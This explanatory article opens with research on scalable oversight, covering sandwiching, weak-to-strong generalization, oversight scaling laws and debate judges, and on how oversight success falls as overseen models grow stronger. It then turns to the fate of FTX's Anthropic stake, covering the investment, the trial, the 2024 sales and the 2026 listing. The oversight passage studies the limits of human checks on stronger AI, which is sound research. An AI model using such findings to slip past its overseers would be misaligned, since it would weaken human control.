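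Recchia and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments on people working with AI. When the AI was better than the people, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. A participant who wanted a high score on GPQA today should therefore always agree with the model, but would then no longer be overseeing it.

Experts also become less reliable as judges, because when a specialist disagrees with a model that scores higher, nobody can assume the specialist is right. Answer keys exist only for questions people have already settled. Some researchers have applied sandwiching to tasks without a simple answer key. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a non-expert directs a model that writes the requirements for a piece of software, and an expert who took no part evaluates the document. This is closer to the "fuzzy" tasks Cotra had in mind, but it still needs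 an expert who can tell good work from bad.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tried to study the case without such an expert. They used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained it on a task, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the large model on the correct labels. Suppose the small model scores 60%, and the large model scores 75% when trained on the small model's labels and 80% when trained on the correct ones. The weak supervision has then recovered 15 of the 20 points between the small model's score and the large model's best, or three quarters.

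This can work because the large model already has most of the ability, and the labels only need to indicate which task it should do. But the model may also learn to copy the supervisor's mistakes. When GPT-4 was trained with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 and given some encouragement to trust its own answers, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The method did much less well at predicting which chat answers people prefer, which RLHF depends on. The researchers also measured their success against correct labels, which the supervisors of a superhuman model would not have.

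In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues measured how oversight changes with the gap in ability between overseers and the systems they oversee. They gave both chess-style ratings in four games, including a debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarizes the result as showing that debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but that every method did worse as the overseen system grew stronger. At a gap of 400 points, where the stronger side is expected to win about ten games out of eleven, oversight succeeded about half the time in debate and less than 15% of the time in each of the other three games.

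Both of these studies used models in place of human supervisors, and the newest evidence casts doubt on whether models are good substitutes. Carro and colleagues gave their debates to AI judges as well as to people. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may be due to chance. Most of the other AI settings showed no gain comparable to the human one. Testing an oversight method on a weaker model may therefore wrongly suggest that it will help people, or that it won't.

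## What happened to FTX's stake in Anthropic?

FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.34 billion, well over twice what Sam Bankman-Fried had paid for it. The same shares would have been worth about $43 billion at the close of Anthropic's first day of trading, 19 November 2026. Bankman-Fried and some of FTX's customers have criticized the sale, but the administrators had good reasons for it at the time.

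### The investment

Bankman-Fried controlled both FTX, where customers bought and stored cryptocurrencies, and Alameda Research, a trading firm. The money for Anthropic came through Alameda. Reports differ on whether the investment was made in late 2021 or spring 2022, and both dates can be right. Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026) explains that an entity linked to Alameda committed $500 million in October 2021, and that this money became about 44.5 million preferred shares in the April 2022 round. The company database Kando lists an investment of $499,999,900 by Clifton Bay Investments. Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, two of Bankman-Fried's closest colleagues, also invested in the round under their own names.

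The $500 million bought 13.56% of Anthropic, which implies that the whole company was worth about $3.7 billion. The money mattered a great deal to such a small laboratory. Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026) ("The most regrettable investment ever") points out that Microsoft backed OpenAI and Google owned DeepMind, while Anthropic had no such backer.

Mutual acquaintances had introduced Bankman-Fried to Dario Amodei soon after Amodei left OpenAI, and both men worried about the risks of powerful AI. Bankman-Fried was also one of several early investors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good using evidence and calculation.

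Amodei told Big Technology in 2025 that Bankman-Fried had seemed a good fit because he expected rapid progress in AI and cared about safety. But Amodei had also seen enough "red flags" to keep Bankman-Fried off the board and give him non-voting shares. Amodei said Bankman-Fried's conduct turned out to be far worse than he had imagined.

Amodei gave this account more than two years after the collapse, when he had good reason to distance himself from Bankman-Fried, and he did not say what the red flags were. The share terms are better evidence of caution than his recollection, since Anthropic must have agreed to them before the fraud became known. But founders often want to withhold votes from a large investor simply to stay in control, and Amodei took the money despite whatever he had noticed.

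### The collapse and the risk to Anthropic

On 2 November 2022, the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of FTT, a token that FTX itself had created. Four days later, Changpeng Zhao announced that Binance, the rival exchange he headed, would sell its FTT, and FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money. According to his testimony in Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive's *Samuel Bankman-Fried — Direct/Cross (Part 4)* (2023), Bankman-Fried asked Zhao late on the 7th or early on the 8th to consider buying FTX. Binance signed a letter of intent later on the 8th but pulled out about a day afterwards. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, with about $8 billion missing from its customers' accounts. Anthropic had published its sandwiching experiment a week earlier, on 4 November.

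Anthropic already had FTX's money, so the collapse did not leave it suddenly short of funds. The danger was that a stranger might end up with a seventh of the company, because the FTX estate (the bankrupt companies under court-supervised administrators) would clearly have to sell its Anthropic shares. Anthropic's governing documents were not public, so outsiders could not tell whether the shares carried votes or whether Anthropic could refuse a buyer. Even if the shares were non-voting, a buyer might have gained voting power, because such shares can gain votes when they change hands. According to Anthropic's 2026 registration statement, its non-voting Class N shares generally become voting shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. It is not clear whether FTX's shares had a similar term.

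The estate could also have tried to get the cash back. Administrators can sue to recover payments that a failed company made before its collapse, especially fraudulent ones. But a recipient that acted in good faith and gave fair value in return has a defense, and Anthropic had given shares. The estate eventually sold the shares instead.

Anthropic had little trouble raising money, though the investigation of its largest backer might have made new investors wary. By June 2023 it had raised $750 million in several months, according to the news site Semafor. Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024) lists a round that closed in spring 2023 at $11.23 a share, the same price FTX had paid. The unchanged price was a mild disappointment for an AI company in the months after ChatGPT's release, and FTX's collapse may have contributed to it.

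Anthropic seems to have made no public statement about FTX in November 2022. When Semafor asked about the stake the following June, the company declined to comment.

### The trial

Prosecutors established that FTX had secretly passed customers' funds to Alameda, and Huxiu reports that those funds included the $500 million invested in Anthropic, the company's largest early investment. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024. An appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026, writing that he had used FTX as a "personal piggy bank" and spent customers' money on real estate, political contributions and investments (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*).

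By the time of the trial, Anthropic's value was rising quickly, and the defense hoped to present the investment as proof of Bankman-Fried's good judgment. Prosecutors asked Kaplan to exclude evidence of the stake's current value. Kaplan did not let the defense argue that Bankman-Fried had meant to return the money, or that he could have returned it if his investments had been given time. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that the appeals court found no error in this.

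The court relied on *Kousisis v. United States*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision. Under that decision, a person commits fraud by using an important false statement to trick someone into handing over money or property, whether or not the victim ends up poorer. FTX had told its customers that their money was safe while Alameda was spending it. The fraud was therefore complete before anyone knew how Anthropic would do, and a later gain on the investment could not undo it.

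Bankman-Fried also asked for a new trial based on new evidence, and Kaplan refused in 2026. In a passage quoted by Molly White, who writes a newsletter about the crypto industry, Kaplan found that the evidence was in substance the same "facts" he had excluded at the trial. Bankman-Fried had conceded before the trial that they were "irrelevant, speculative, and unduly prejudicial".

White writes in another issue that Anthropic's success "substantially helped to fund restitution" for the victims. The $1.34 billion from the shares is about a sixth of the $8 billion that customers lost.

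### The sales

The estate first tried to sell its Anthropic shares in June 2023. Its bankers, Perella Weinberg, quietly offered them to investors and discussed whether to hold some back in case AI companies became more valuable. In March the bankers had sold rights to 800 million units of an obscure crypto token for $96 million, and by June the tokens would have been worth $730 million. Semafor warned that selling the Anthropic shares might become "one of the great missed opportunities of all time". The estate paused the sale that month.

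The stake was worth $500 million at the spring 2023 price, so the estate made more than $800 million extra by waiting about a year to sell.

Meanwhile, customers were arguing over who should get the gains. In January 2024, bankruptcy judge John Dorsey ruled that customers' claims would be valued at prices on the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. The cryptocurrency SOL traded at $16 that day, about 9% of its price in April 2024 (Fortune, 2024). A customer who had left 100 SOL with FTX could therefore claim $1,600, although buying them back in April 2024 would have cost nearly $18,000. Such customers had a strong interest in how much the estate's other assets earned. When the estate sold the last of its Anthropic shares, some creditors argued that the shares should benefit FTX's customers, according to BeInCrypto's *Bankrupt FTX to Earn $800 Million from Anthropic Stake Sale* (2024). They had a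 moral case, since customers' money had bought the shares.

The court approved a sale in February 2024, and the estate sold the shares in two parts. The first brought in $884 million. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* lists the main buyers from the court filing:

- ATIC Third International Investment Company, which has ties to the Abu Dhabi government, bought about 16 million shares for nearly $500 million.
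- Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried had his first job, bought nearly $100 million worth.
- Funds managed by Fidelity bought nearly 1.5 million shares for just over $44 million.

The second part of the sale, reported in a filing of 31 May, brought in $452.2 million. The venture capital firm G Squared paid $135 million for 4.5 million shares, and more than 20 other funds bought the rest, so no single outsider acquired FTX's position in Anthropic.

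Some later coverage gets the buyers wrong. In *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, Grigera Naón (2026) writes that Jane Street spent $1.34 billion, but the estate received that amount from all the buyers together, and Grigera Naón also lists the Abu Dhabi fund and the Ford Foundation as buyers. At $30 a share, Jane Street's $100 million bought about 3.3 million shares. If it kept them all and bought no more, they were worth about $3.2 billion at the end of the first day of trading, a large profit but less than a tenth of the reported windfall.

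### What the shares would be worth now

FTX paid $500 million for 44.5 million shares, or about $11.23 each. The estate received $1.336 billion for them, or $30.00 each. At Anthropic's closing price of $97.17 on 19 November 2026, 44.5 million shares would be worth about $4.3 billion. Basis Desk values the stake at $43.28 billion, which is right only if Anthropic had in the meantime split each share into ten, which would have increased the number of shares without changing the value of anyone's holding.

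Anthropic's size supports the idea of a ten-for-one stock split. At $78 a share, the top of the price range it proposed before the listing, the company would be worth roughly $1.4 trillion, which means about 18 billion shares. Without a split, FTX's 44.5 million shares would be about 0.25% of the company, down from 7.84% in early 2024. New share issues could hardly have shrunk the stake that much in under three years. With a ten-for-one split, the stake would be about 2.5%.

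The table shows what all of FTX's shares were worth at different times, with the earlier prices divided by ten to allow for the split.

| | Price per share | Value of the whole stake |
|---|---|---|
| FTX's purchase | $1.12 | $0.5 billion |
| Estate's sales, 2024 | $3.00 | $1.34 billion |
| Offering price, 18 November 2026 | $83.00 | $37.0 billion |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $49.7 billion |
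| Close, 19 November | $97.17 | $43.3 billion |
| Close, 24 November | $81.91 | $36.5 billion |

The last price comes from Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). Within three trading days of the first close, the amount FTX's stake would have been worth fell by almost $7 billion. The estate also could not have sold all its shares at the market price. Anthropic and its founders offered 980 million shares, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), and another 445 million from a seller known to need cash would have pushed the price down.

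Some estimates of the loss are far higher. EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) multiplies the 7.84% that FTX owned in 2024 by a possible valuation of $1.5 trillion. EconoTimes acknowledges that this leaves out later dilution, the fall in an investor's percentage when a company issues new shares to others. Dilution had already reduced FTX's stake from 13.56% to 7.84% before the estate sold anything, and Anthropic continued to issue shares after that. If the stake had fallen to about 2.5%, it would be worth some $37 billion at that valuation, less than a third of the EconoTimes figure.

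### Was it a mistake to sell?

In a November 2026 interview with the New York Times, which Grigera Naón summarizes, Bankman-Fried expressed frustration at the sale of FTX's Anthropic shares and criticized the administrators. He has long maintained that FTX was solvent, by which he means that it had more assets than debts. On paper, the Anthropic shares alone would now be worth more than three times the roughly $11 billion that customers, investors and lenders lost.

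That does not help his case about November 2022. The stake had cost $500 million, and $8 billion was missing. Customers who asked for their money that week needed cash, and FTX could not pay them with shares in a private company that had no product.

His complaint about the administrators is more reasonable, because they had already gained once by waiting and their own bankers had considered keeping part of the stake. If they had sold only the first $884 million worth in 2024, the remaining 15 million old shares would have been worth about $14.6 billion at the first day's close, which is more than everyone's losses combined.

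But the administrators did not know this, and it was not their job to bet on it. Semafor explained in 2023 that administrators have to get as much as they can for a failed company's assets, but quickly enough to pay its creditors. FTX's customers had been waiting since November 2022. CoinGape's *FTX Exchange No Longer Have A Stake In AI Startup Anthropic* describes the sale as FTX's way of making sure that creditors got paid. Anthropic might also have failed. Semafor wrote in 2023 that larger rivals could crush it.

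The price was also fair, though Grigera Naón calls it a "firesale" price. The estate received $30.00 a share, the same price that Notice.co lists for most of the stock in Anthropic's own funding round of early 2024, when the buyers were professional investors who were free to wait. To get more, the administrators would have had to predict Anthropic's growth better than the market did.

Their other sales show how much hindsight affects the argument. In 2024 they sold between 25 and 30 million SOL, which the owners could not yet trade freely, at about $64 each. Customers were furious, and by January 2025 SOL had reached $293. On 20 November 2026, the day after Anthropic's first day of trading, it was back to about $68. An estate that held everything would have made a fortune on Anthropic but almost nothing on SOL, unless it had also sold the SOL at the right time.

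It is also uncertain how much of the gain from a later sale would have reached the customers. Dorsey had fixed their claims at their value on 11 November 2022. Under ordinary bankruptcy rules, any surplus after creditors are paid in full with interest goes to the company's owners, and Bankman-Fried was FTX's largest owner. He probably would not have kept his share, because the criminal court had ordered him to forfeit $11 billion, but the customers would have needed a new settlement or court ruling to receive any of the surplus.
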